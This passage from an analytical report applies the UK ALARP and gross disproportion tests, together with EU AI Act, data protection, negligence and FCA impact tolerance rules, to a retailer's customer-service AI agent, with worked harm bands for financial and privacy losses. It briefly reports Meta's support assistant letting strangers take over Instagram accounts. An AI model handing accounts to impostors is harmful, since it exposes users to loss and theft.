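Critics complain that nobody knows how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross. The courts have never given a number, and HSE admits that it has no formula. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, criticised the test itself, calling it "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that asks only what was reasonably practicable. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, treats the remark as a reason to reform the law. Fingleton reports that people disagree about whether the remark binds other courts, and that earlier cases also disagree over whether the disproportion has to be gross.

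Uncertainty about the disproportion factor affects few decisions, because good practice settles most questions and many of the rest have the same answer under any plausible factor. It is a bigger problem when a firm assesses its own controls, because a manager who has seen that a control costs four times its benefit can then choose a factor of 3 and reject the control. The retailer can largely prevent this by setting its factors, with reasons, before anyone estimates what a control will cost.

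Economists object more fundamentally that any factor above 1 requires people to spend more on safety than the safety is worth. HSE took its value for preventing a death from the appraisal of road schemes. At UKOPA's figure of £2.5 million and a factor of 10, a company could have to spend £25 million for each death it expects to prevent, while the same money spent on roads at £2.5 million per death would prevent ten. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* partly supports the economists, in that it favours curbing risk management where the benefits do not justify the costs.

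This objection is strong when one public body is dividing a fixed budget, but weaker against a private company, whose savings from leaving out a safety device would not go to road repairs. The company also keeps the savings while other people bear the risk, and it usually produces the estimates, so a margin in favour of those people is a reasonable precaution against optimistic figures. HSE similarly observes that a ratio of 2 may not differ significantly from 1 after allowing for uncertainty.

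None of this shows that the factor should be as high as 10. When a refund arrives late and the retailer can repay it with interest, a factor only a little above 1 seems enough. The case for a higher factor is stronger when the retailer cannot make up for the loss, such as when a customer's address has reached a violent former partner.

A third complaint is that the test leads to over-engineering. Fingleton gives examples from the review of Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit as good practice, though the limit came from Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. One alternative needed a 230-metre ramp structure. The regulator eventually accepted the original layout, after much time and expense. The designers also added costly air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth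 of the legal dose limit. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by successfully arguing for proportionate earthquake protection.

Fingleton explains that companies often find it cheaper to add a control than to argue with an inspector. Each new plant then sets the standard for the next, even though the risk has not grown. These examples are a poor argument against the gross disproportion test. The ramp was grossly disproportionate by Fingleton's account, and the filters may well have been too, so applying the test properly should have ruled them out. HSE already tells its staff that ALARP does not require every possible control or a continual rise in standards.

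The evidence is also one-sided. Fingleton's taskforce did not publish references for its case studies, partly to let people speak freely. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue, in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), that the government's drive for nuclear deregulation rests on assumption rather than evidence and plays down safety risks. For a firm launching an AI agent, over-engineering is probably a smaller danger than doing too little, because no inspector is demanding extra safety measures and the project team usually wants to launch.

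### What the taskforce recommended and what has changed

Fingleton recommends regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act that would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. The factors would be the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the scale of the possible harm, the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, any official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, says it submitted a substantively identical test to the taskforce.

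Under such a test, a dutyholder could more easily refuse a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves. The last consideration would matter a good deal if firms applied the test to agents, because a retailer could then argue that a control would make its agent pointless and inconvenience the agent's other users. At present, the benefits of an activity mainly affect whether people will tolerate its risk, and have much less effect on whether the firm has done enough to reduce it.

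A second recommendation is that ministers direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to. For nuclear sites, that would largely remove the distinction between the tolerability regions and the legal duty. Fingleton also wants dutyholders, rather than regulators, to identify relevant good practice, and to look for it in other high-hazard industries.

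The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle but was more cautious about the details. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, which appears to be a smaller change than abolishing the term. It also promised to consult by the summer, maintain the protection of workers and the public, and finalise any changes by the end of 2026. It planned to convene an expert panel to define the regions for the nuclear sector and to leave HSE's framework unchanged.

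Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September. Some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late.

The regulators have moved faster on the changes they control. ONR has published a policy explaining that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and has revised its safety case guidance to encourage clearer, more proportionate arguments, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). It has also consulted on new Safety Assessment Principles, the main standards its inspectors use, and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, as nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new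 regulatory principles* (2026) reports.

No version of the duty binds a retailer that borrows the test for refunds and customer records, so it can proceed without waiting for any of this, but it needs to choose between "gross" and merely "proportionate". The older, stricter "gross" version looks like the better choice, because no regulator checks the retailer's calculations on behalf of the people its agent could harm.

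## Where the test is law and how it differs from other tests

A retailer can choose its own version of the ALARP test for refunds, but not for an agent that could injure someone or make them ill.

### When the duty binds an agent

Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires them, with the same qualification, to run their business without putting other people's health or safety at risk. Neither section mentions particular technologies, so the duties apply whenever a firm's use of an AI agent exposes workers or the public to a risk of injury or illness.

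A firm that breaks its duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 commits a crime even if nobody is hurt. In a 1993 case about legionella at the Science Museum in London, the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had breathed in the bacteria, because exposing the public to the risk was enough. Under section 40, the accused firm has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

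Suppose the retailer has a second agent that schedules maintenance for its warehouse forklifts. If the agent postpones a brake repair to keep a forklift working through a busy week, the forklift could crush someone. The ALARP duty applies to the retailer's use of this agent. Such agents may become common. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* reports that HSE found about 250 cases of AI use in the industries it regulates, and that maintenance was one of the four main areas of use.

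The duty does not cover the customer-service agent's handling of refunds, because losing £30 is not an injury. But the duty depends on the risk, and the same agent can create other kinds of risk. HSE (2026) reports that 1.9 million workers suffered work-related ill health in 2024/25, with mental health conditions the main cause. If the agent's mistakes left a few employees facing angry customers all day, the retailer would have to control their stress so far as is reasonably practicable. It is less clear whether section 3 would apply if the agent gave a customer's address to a violent former partner, since the immediate danger would come from someone else's crime.

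### HSE's position and a new duty in Australia

HSE has not created a separate test for AI. It explains in its statement on AI that the Act applies whatever technology a firm uses. A firm must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work and reduce the risk, including the risk from cyber attacks, so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE wants AI risk to become familiar enough that firms manage it like any other risk. It plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI.

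The retailer may not see an HSE inspector, because local councils enforce the Act in most shops. According to the minutes of HSE's January 2026 board meeting, councils have trouble recruiting and keeping competent staff for this work. They therefore seem unlikely to scrutinise a retailer's scheduling agent closely for now.

Australia's safety laws also use the phrase "reasonably practicable", and their definition includes whether the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk. New South Wales has now expressly applied this standard to AI. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which is broad enough to include any AI agent. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that such a system does not put workers'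 health and safety at risk when allocating work. The business must also consider whether the allocation leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination.

LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* describes the NSW duty as Australia's first express safety duty for digital work systems. The duty protects only workers, so it would cover an agent that assigns night shifts but not one that handles customer refunds.

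The bill became law on 18 February 2026, but most of it did not take effect that day. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, the main duties begin on a date to be proclaimed. That date will come after the regulator has published guidelines on a new power for permit holders, typically union officials, to inspect these systems. The regulator was still developing the guidelines in June. Other states may follow. The ACTU, Australia's national union federation, reports in *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* that an October 2026 review of the country's model safety laws called for a national strategy on AI at work.

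### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own test for residual risk in Article 9, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and other listed uses, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 9 binds the provider, though Article 25 can make a deployer count as a provider. Customer service is not a listed use, so Article 9 would not normally cover the retailer's refund agent, even if the retailer sold to customers in the EU. It could cover an agent that assigned tasks to employees based on their individual behaviour.

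The Act as passed in 2024 applied these rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A firm selling AI systems in the EU should check the latest version of the Act for the date that applies to it.

Under the Act, a provider can stop reducing risk once it has eliminated or reduced the risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, is "judged to be acceptable". *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not fully explain how to make that judgement.

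The Commission's first draft was stricter and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". During the EU negotiations, Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) that this wording was unworkable. A provider can always add another control, so the wording sets no stopping point.

EU medical device law used the phrase "as far as possible", which an international standard treated as similar to ALARP until the Commission objected in 2010. The European version of the standard then required manufacturers to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a product was safe enough to sell. One piece of trade advice was for manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document. In practice, certifiers accepted "state of the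 art" controls as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible, and "state of the art" often seemed to mean whatever good companies in the industry were already doing.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same to happen with AI, and thought that large technology companies would set the standard for commercial reasons. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which introduced reasonableness, and suggested ALARP as a possible compromise. They considered ALARP well suited to AI because the disproportion it requires grows with the risk, and AI can cause grave harms that are individually unlikely.

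There is also a good case for the stricter wording, and they acknowledge much of it. Providers save money when they resolve uncertain estimates in their own favour. A test that ignores cost gives them less opportunity to do so, and it shows that regulators won't tolerate recklessness. Weighing cost against people's rights is also a political judgement, and engineers at a technology company have no public mandate to make it. The evidence that strict wording leads companies to hide their cost calculations is fairly thin, consisting mostly of reactions from the medical device industry. Still, their main point seems right. Every provider stops reducing risk at some point, and it is easier to challenge a cost argument that the provider has written down.

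The final Act took "as far as technically feasible" from the Parliament's draft but left out the Parliament's requirement that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable. It also adopted a limit proposed by the Council, which represents the member states: Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. The clause on reducing risk doesn't mention cost, but a provider could argue that an extremely expensive measure is not reasonable. It is unclear how far that argument would succeed.

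### Data protection and negligence

The retailer's agent reads customer records, so data protection law applies to it. Article 32 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, requires security "appropriate to the risk". To decide what is appropriate, a firm takes into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. Cost is therefore a legitimate reason to stop adding security measures, even when it is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

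Cost matters less under other data protection duties. A firm may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose, so if the agent can issue refunds without seeing customers' dates of birth, the retailer should withhold those dates from it, even if changing the database is expensive. If the retailer's impact assessment finds a high risk to customers that the retailer cannot reduce, the retailer must consult the data protection regulator before it starts using the agent. For personal data, this partly restores the outside check that is missing when a firm applies ALARP to itself.

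Negligence law requires the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. Fraser and Bello y Villarino list four factors that common-law courts consider: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions, and how far the precautions would reduce the usefulness of the activity. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), an American judge expressed the core of this as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which:

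B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely calculate these values precisely, and mostly try to avoid an obvious mismatch between the precaution and the risk. Under the formula, though, a firm may stop as soon as the next precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1.

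In a negligence case, a court can also excuse a firm for rejecting a precaution that would spoil a valuable service. That argument counts for much less under ALARP. The claimant has to prove negligence and must have suffered some damage, while the ALARP duty applies before anything goes wrong.

For many of the agent's errors, neither standard of care is the main issue. English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. If the law or the retailer's own terms entitle a customer to a refund, the retailer owes the money no matter how carefully it designed the agent.

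### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

AI developers often use methods other than the ALARP test to decide whether to release a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with established risk management and finds that they often fit poorly with it.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. For example, a developer might set one at the point where a model could help someone make a biological weapon. This uses what a model can do as a stand-in for the risk it poses. Ziosi and colleagues object that this often neglects the circumstances in which people use the model. Thresholds still make sense for a model provider, which cannot foresee every use of its model. But a deployer learns little about its own residual risk from knowing that a model stayed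 below a threshold.

Marginal risk is the difference between a system's risk and a baseline. Developers have used baselines such as human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. European transport regulation has a similar principle, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. The comparison can show whether a change increases risk, but not whether the remaining risk is as low as it should be.

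Suppose the retailer's employees show a customer's record to the wrong person once in every 10,000 requests, and the agent does so once in every 20,000. The agent halves the risk, but at 200,000 requests a year it still exposes ten people's records. If a cheap identity check would prevent half of those errors, the retailer does not meet ALARP until it adds the check. Employees' past performance is a sensible minimum standard for an agent that replaces them, but ALARP can require the retailer to reduce the risk further.

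A moving baseline is worse because it can hide a large total increase in risk. If each new version of an agent is 10 per cent riskier than the last, every update looks like a small change, but the risk has more than doubled after eight updates. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the same effect can occur across the industry when developers measure themselves against one another's models.

They also argue that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify. This criticism applies less to ALARP where a firm can rely on good practice instead of calculating costs and benefits.

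Some developers now support release decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British industry has long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that much of the AI work has lost an important part of the method. AI safety cases tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, the safety case argues that an engine is safe to use because engineers reduced its risks at each stage of design, and testing is only one part of the argument.

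The same criticism applies to a retailer whose launch paper presents a low error rate in trials but leaves out the controls the retailer considered and rejected.

### A low risk can still be unfair

All these tests are mainly about how much risk remains or how hard the firm has tried to reduce it. Van Lier and colleagues argue that this is not enough. In their view, a residual risk is acceptable only if there are credible limits on the harm, the firm can publicly justify imposing the risk, and the firm can revise its judgement as circumstances change. They write about robots that keep learning after release, but much of their argument applies to agents too.

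The requirement to justify the risk adds most to ALARP. A system that harms very few people can still be unfair, for instance if all the harm falls on workers or vulnerable users. Van Lier and colleagues therefore ask who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. They add that people's willingness to use a technology doesn't show its risks are ethically acceptable, because users may lack information or realistic alternatives.

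HSE's framework covers part of this by limiting individual risk and considering societal concerns. It gives less attention to redress, because compensation can't undo a death. Redress matters much more for the retailer, which can reverse many of its agent's mistakes if customers can report them. When Meta's support assistant let strangers take over Instagram accounts, victims complained that they could not reach a human. A retailer whose agent made the same mistake less often would still struggle to justify the risk if its customers could not get help.

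### One control under each test

Suppose the retailer's customers already log in with a password and a code sent by text message. The retailer is considering adding an automated phone call to the number on file before its agent changes an account's email address. The calls would cost £40,000 a year, net of the retailer's own savings. They would prevent £10,000 a year of expected loss to customers whose accounts impostors would otherwise take over. The retailer has already chosen a disproportion factor of 5 for this kind of harm.

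| Test | Does it bind the retailer here? | Must the retailer add the call? |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | No, the retailer has adopted it voluntarily | Yes. The cost is 4 times the benefit, which is below the factor of 5 |
| Article 9 of the AI Act | No, customer service is not a listed use | Yes, on a literal reading, because the call is technically feasible |
| Data protection's security duty | Yes | Unclear. Cost counts, but so do the risk and the state of the art |
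| Negligence | Only if a customer suffers a loss that the courts will compensate | Probably not. The call costs more than the harm it prevents |
| Capability threshold | No, it is a model developer's policy | The threshold gives no answer, because it concerns the model and not the account controls |
| Marginal risk | No | No, if impostors succeed no more often than they did with employees |

If the calls cost between £10,000 and £50,000 a year, ALARP would require the retailer to pay for them and the negligence formula would not. Below that range both tests would require the calls, and above it neither would.

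The security duty applies whatever the retailer decides about ALARP. If the data protection regulator considered the phone call necessary for appropriate security, the retailer could not use its chosen factor to justify omitting the call.

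## Setting bands for financial loss

The retailer can decide whether to add a phone call by comparing its cost with the takeovers it prevents. That comparison doesn't show whether the remaining losses are too large to impose on customers. To judge that, the retailer needs its own version of HSE's three regions, with boundaries suited to financial loss.

Setting such bands requires a person who bears the risk, a unit, a period, and two boundaries with a reason for each. HSE's limits for death have all of these. The person is a worker or a member of the public, the unit is the chance of death, the period is a year, and the reasons are mostly comparisons with risks people already faced. A launch paper that lists "losses of up to £50,000" as tolerable gives a unit and one boundary, but omits who loses the money, over what period, and why £50,000 is the right figure.

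HSE has proposed numerical boundaries only for the risk of death, but says the framework can in principle apply to all hazards. It often sees no need for explicit boundaries, because legislation, guidance or good practice already implies them. Firms that deploy agents have much less settled practice to rely on, so they have more reason to write their boundaries down.

### Bands in another unit

HSE's own rules on hazardous substances show that bands can use a different unit. Under the scheme HSE described in 2001, regulators set limits in terms of how much of a substance workers could breathe in, because they usually lacked the data to link years of exposure to a probability of cancer or asthma.

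HSE set two kinds of exposure limit. For a substance that seemed harmless below some level, specialists took the exposure at which studies had found no adverse effect and applied a safety factor to get an occupational exposure standard. This standard lay in or close to the broadly acceptable region, and HSE set one only where employers could meet it through good practice. For a substance with serious effects and no identifiable safe level, HSE set a maximum exposure limit at the level employers could reasonably achieve in the activity where exposure was hardest to control. Any exposure above this limit was intolerable, and even below it employers had to reduce exposure as far as was reasonably practicable.

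HSE notes that neither kind of limit corresponds to its figures for the risk of death. By the same reasoning, the retailer may set its bands in pounds and days, with a separate set for each kind of harm. HSE's ways of choosing the boundaries are harder to copy. Toxicologists can look for the dose at which people start to fall ill, but the retailer has no comparable studies of the loss at which customers start to suffer. And if firms set the upper limit at the level achievable for the agent that is hardest to control, the limit would be too lenient for all the others.

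HSE also adjusts its numbers to the decision being made. It advises planning authorities against significant new housing near a chemical plant if a hypothetical resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, which is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses is generally cheaper than making existing ones safer. An agent that has not launched is in a similar position to the unbuilt houses, so the retailer can reasonably set stricter limits for a launch than for a service that customers already depend on.

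### Why the limits for death do not convert into money

A firm might be tempted to skip this work and convert HSE's limits into pounds. Government economists already put a money value on preventing a death, so the firm could multiply each limit by that value. A round £2 million gives these results:

| HSE's boundary | Yearly risk of death | Converted to expected loss per person a year |
|---|---|---|
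| Broadly acceptable below this level | 1 in 1,000,000 | £2 |
| Unacceptable above this level, for the public | 1 in 10,000 | £200 |
| Unacceptable above this level, for workers | 1 in 1,000 | £2,000 |

The current official value is slightly higher. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at work, made up of £1,694,000 in human cost and the rest in financial costs such as lost output. The road-safety value for Great Britain is £2,411,659 at 2023 prices, according to Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*. Using HSE's value raises the public's upper limit from £200 to about £226, but the conversion fails whichever value the firm uses.

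The value of preventing a death is a price for small changes in risk. In HSE's example, an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. The value is then £1 million, because 100,000 such people would together pay that much to prevent one expected death. This does not mean that any of them would agree to die for £1 million. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) therefore restricts such values to policies that affect whole groups, and rules them out for decisions about a known individual and for compensation claims.

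HSE set the upper limit on grounds of equity and did not derive it from a price. When HSE wrote R2P2, it valued preventing a death from cancer at twice the usual figure, but it did not set a separate upper limit for cancer. On the round figures above, the same limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore convert to £200 for an accident and £400 for cancer.

Expected loss also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. An expected loss of £200 a year could mean that a customer is certain to lose £200, or has a 1 in 100 chance of losing £20,000. A customer who could easily absorb a £200 loss might never recover from losing £20,000. HSE's limits avoid this problem because they count a single outcome, death, whereas financial losses vary in size.

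The money value belongs in ALARP calculations, but the retailer doesn't need it even there for lost refunds, because the customers' loss is already in pounds.

### What to measure instead

How much a loss harms a customer depends heavily on how much money they have left. If a £300 refund arrives a month late, a customer with savings may hardly notice, but one without savings may miss a rent payment. The retailer rarely knows what its customers have in the bank and would be intruding if it asked. It can instead use a hypothetical person, as HSE does, and set its limits to protect a customer who has no savings.

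A financial loss, unlike a death, can often be reversed. The retailer can repay the money with interest and cover any bank charges that the delay caused. The severity of the loss therefore depends on how long the customer goes without the money as well as on the amount. But repayment depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and a customer whose refund is £2 short may never notice. The retailer should treat a loss as recoverable only if it has a reliable way to find the error and pay the money back.

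The total loss across customers matters too. HSE warns that a hazard can pose a low average risk to each individual and still cause more harm across the population than society will accept. A firm can easily overlook small financial losses that add up in this way, because few customers complain about losing pennies. But a limit on the total isn't enough by itself, since it would allow one customer to bear the whole loss. HM Treasury similarly asks policymakers to check that the distribution of costs and benefits is acceptable, as well as their sum.

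### Intolerable harm in financial regulation

UK financial regulators already use an upper boundary that reflects some of these points. It comes from the operational resilience rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep its services going, or restore them quickly, when something such as a cyber attack disrupts them. The rules took effect in March 2022.

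A firm covered by the rules must identify its important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the maximum disruption it can tolerate. The FCA defines this as the point at which further disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. *Building operational resilience*, the FCA's 2021 policy statement behind the rules, describes intolerable harm as "harm from which consumers cannot easily recover", such as when a firm cannot restore a client to the correct financial position afterwards. The FCA treats "harm" and "inconvenience" as milder categories and expects firms to put both right so that customers suffer no lasting effects.

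The firm sets the tolerance itself. Some firms asked the FCA to clarify intolerable harm and to benchmark tolerances across the sector. The FCA left the judgement to firms, because what counts as intolerable varies between them, but gave them a list of factors to consider. These include the number of customers affected, how vulnerable they are and how much they lose. Every tolerance must include a length of time, and firms may add other measures, such as the number of transactions. The FCA illustrates this with three invented firms:

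| Firm | Service | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| E-wallet provider | Access to accounts | 2 hours, because some users have no other way to reach their money |
| Motor insurer | Claims handling | 2 days, because customers may need a courtesy car |
| Fund manager | Placing orders for investors | No single tolerance, but the firm already has a £30 million threshold for payouts on trading errors |

The first two limits are based on what a customer needs. The £30 million threshold measures what the firm pays out, so it is a poor guide to how badly any one investor could be harmed.

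Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. A year later, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported good progress. Firms had invested in secure backups and standby data centres, and boards were using the annual self-assessments to decide what to fund. But many firms would still struggle to stay within tolerance during a severe cyber attack or a major failure at a supplier. The tolerances have evidently influenced spending, although the FCA's review doesn't show how much harm they have prevented.

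Firms have had more trouble deciding where the boundary lies. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) finds that its clients can describe harm but often struggle with the idea of intolerable harm. The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London, has tried to make the grades more concrete. Its *Indicators of Harm* (2025) describes harm as leaving customers at a disadvantage that the firm can remedy, and inconvenience as a short-term effect with no adverse financial impact. Firms can combine these grades with the percentage of customers affected.

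The boundary will also matter for incident reporting. From March 2027, firms will have to report an incident to the FCA if they reasonably believe it risks causing intolerable harm. The reporting thresholds still contain no numbers, according to the law firm TLT's *FCA and PRA publish final rules on operational incident reporting*.

These rules bind banks, insurers, payment companies and some other financial firms, but not ordinary retailers, which would be adopting the idea voluntarily. The FCA's test of whether a customer can easily recover is useful to a retailer because it takes account of both the customer's means and the firm's ability to repay. The time limit is also useful, since the retailer can limit how long its agent's mistakes leave a customer without money, much as the e-wallet provider limits how long its users are locked out.

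An impact tolerance is only part of a band, however, because the retailer needs to limit both how bad an event may be and how often such events may happen. The tolerance limits only severity, since the PRA tells firms to assume that a disruption will happen and to ignore its cause, probability and frequency when they set it. HSE's limits for individuals instead fix the severity at death and limit its probability.

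The FCA also tells firms to set each tolerance for a single disruption, not for several combined, so a long series of small failures could stay within tolerance. The rules mainly cover services that stop working, whereas a faulty agent may do more damage by continuing to run. The PRA does accept that continuing a service can be worse than suspending it, for instance when a firm can no longer trust the underlying data.

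### The retailer's own losses

The bands so far cover harm to others. The retailer can also lose its own money, for example when the agent refunds someone who has no claim, and it needs a separate limit for these losses.

Risk management standards make a similar distinction. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the general standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns the probability and severity of harm to people. Wrong refunds that cost the retailer money fall under the first definition. Risks to customers need the second approach, because a firm can meet all its objectives while its customers are harmed.

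Firms usually judge their own losses against two limits. Risk-bearing capacity is the most that a firm could lose and still meet its obligations. Risk appetite is the smaller amount that it is willing to risk to achieve its aims. Suppose the retailer could absorb a sudden loss of £2 million before it had trouble paying its suppliers, and its board is willing to lose £100,000 a year to the agent's wrong refunds. The £100,000 is a commercial judgement, and the board may raise it if the agent saves enough money elsewhere. The £2 million is a harder limit, and the retailer should compare it with the most the agent could lose in the worst case. An agent that normally wastes £50,000 a year is well within the board's appetite, but a fault that lets it issue refunds all weekend could cause losses beyond the firm's capacity.

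If the retailer combined its own losses with its customers', one could hide the other. Suppose the agent pays £30 to a customer who has no claim and refuses £30 to another who has one. The retailer's total refunds are correct, but one customer is £30 short. The retailer gains from wrongful refusals, so a target for total refunds could reward the agent for making them.

Similarly, insurance can protect the retailer's finances, but it doesn't reduce the number of customers who go without their money. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues leave risk transfer out of their account of risk mitigation.

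The retailer's own losses can also harm other people if they bankrupt it, since customers could lose their stored credit and employees their jobs. The regulators deal with this by keeping the limits for the two kinds of loss separate. The PRA requires a tolerance based on the firm's own soundness. The FCA considers a firm's losses only where they could harm its customers or the financial system.

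### Bands for the retailer's agent

The bands below are a sketch with invented numbers. They assume the agent's 200,000 yearly requests come from 100,000 customers. The "exposed customer" is a hypothetical person who makes fifty requests a year and has no savings. Each limit applies to all the agent's failures combined.

| What the retailer measures over a year | Broadly acceptable below | Unacceptable above |
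|---|---|---|
| Total loss to customers that the retailer does not repay | £2,000 | £20,000 |
| The exposed customer's chance of going without more than £50 for over a week | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| The exposed customer's chance of a loss from which they cannot easily recover | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

The upper limits in the first two rows equal the harm that the retailer's employees currently cause by mistake in this example. The retailer should measure this harm by checking a sample of past refunds, because complaints would miss errors that customers never noticed. The lower limit of £2,000 works out at 2p per customer. At the other lower limit, 1 in 1,000 a year, even the exposed customer would probably never experience the delay.

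The upper limit in the third row is based on the total number of customers ruined. Suppose the retailer decides that it could not defend ruining more than one customer every ten years. That allows one such loss in 2 million requests, so a customer who makes fifty requests a year has a 1 in 40,000 chance of ruin each year. The lower limit uses HSE's figure for death without converting it into money. If people broadly accept a 1 in a million chance of dying, they should also accept the same chance of a lesser harm. This reasoning doesn't work for the upper limit, because a risk that is too high for death might be tolerable for a lesser harm.

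Customers might choose different limits, so the retailer should ask them before it sets its own. As with the disproportion factor, it should fix the limits before it has any estimates to compare with them.

The two extreme cases show why the table needs more than one row. Suppose a fault causes the agent to underpay every customer by £1.50 over the year. This would be broadly acceptable under the converted limits, since £1.50 is less than £2. It would not breach an impact tolerance based on intolerable harm either, because every customer could recover from the loss. But the total is £150,000, more than seven times the upper limit in the first row. The retailer could bring the loss back within its limits by finding the fault and repaying everyone. This would be reasonable because each customer would then have lost only the temporary use of £1.50.

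Now suppose that impostors use the agent to take over one account in every 100,000 requests. In one in ten takeovers, the impostor spends £5,000 on a saved payment card and the customer can't recover from the loss. That would ruin one customer every five years on average. The expected loss from these cases is only £1,000 a year, or 1p per customer, which is well within the limit on the total. The exposed customer's own expected loss is 25p a year, which is also within the converted limits. But that customer has a 1 in 20,000 chance of ruin each year, twice the upper limit in the third row. The retailer would have to at least halve that chance before launch, or stop the agent from changing the details of accounts with saved cards.

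## Setting bands for privacy and reputational harm

The retailer could set its bands for money in pounds and days because it can measure a financial loss and usually repay it. Privacy harm has no common unit, and the retailer can't undo the disclosure once a stranger has seen someone's address.

### Why one scale fails for privacy

In August 2019 the company that ran the Sussex Police pension scheme posted more than 750 benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. Each gave the member's date of birth, national insurance number, salary and pension details. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) records that some members described mild or temporary irritation, and 34 said they had suffered no distress. Others claimed that the mistake had caused or worsened an illness, and 42 of them produced medical reports. One man's statement went to a house owned by his ex-partner's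 parents, and he feared what the ex-partner might do with details of his income.

Sussex Police told those affected that it assessed the risk of harm as low. That was probably right for most of them, but an assessment based on the typical member doesn't reflect the higher risk to the man with the hostile ex-partner. The mistake was also hard to undo, because most of the statements were never returned and nobody knows who read them.

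The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, grades the harm in complaints as low, moderate or high. In one example from its *Harm in complaints*, a charity writes to a domestic abuse survivor at an old address where the abusive ex-partner still lives. The letter includes the survivor's new address, so the survivor has to move again. The ICO grades this harm as high, but might have graded it as moderate if the letter had left out the new address. The grade depends on who the person is and who receives the information, and an AI agent usually won't have either of these facts.

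Small changes in the information disclosed can also change the harm grade. In the ICO's *Proposed data protection harms scale* (2025), an example of low harm was a staff rota that revealed an employee's mental health absence to a small team. On its current page, the ICO keeps the rota but removes the mental health detail, and warns that more sensitive information could raise the grade.

### Whether an infringement can be tolerable

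Some people would object to any tolerable band for privacy, because a firm can infringe a person's rights without causing a loss. In Farley, the Court of Appeal held that the members could allege an infringement without showing that anyone had opened the envelope. On this view, a firm can't use a band to permit itself ten infringements a year, and the retailer can't justify infringing one customer's rights by giving others faster refunds. The ICO's *About this guidance* also warns that firms cannot ignore the law because the risks are low.

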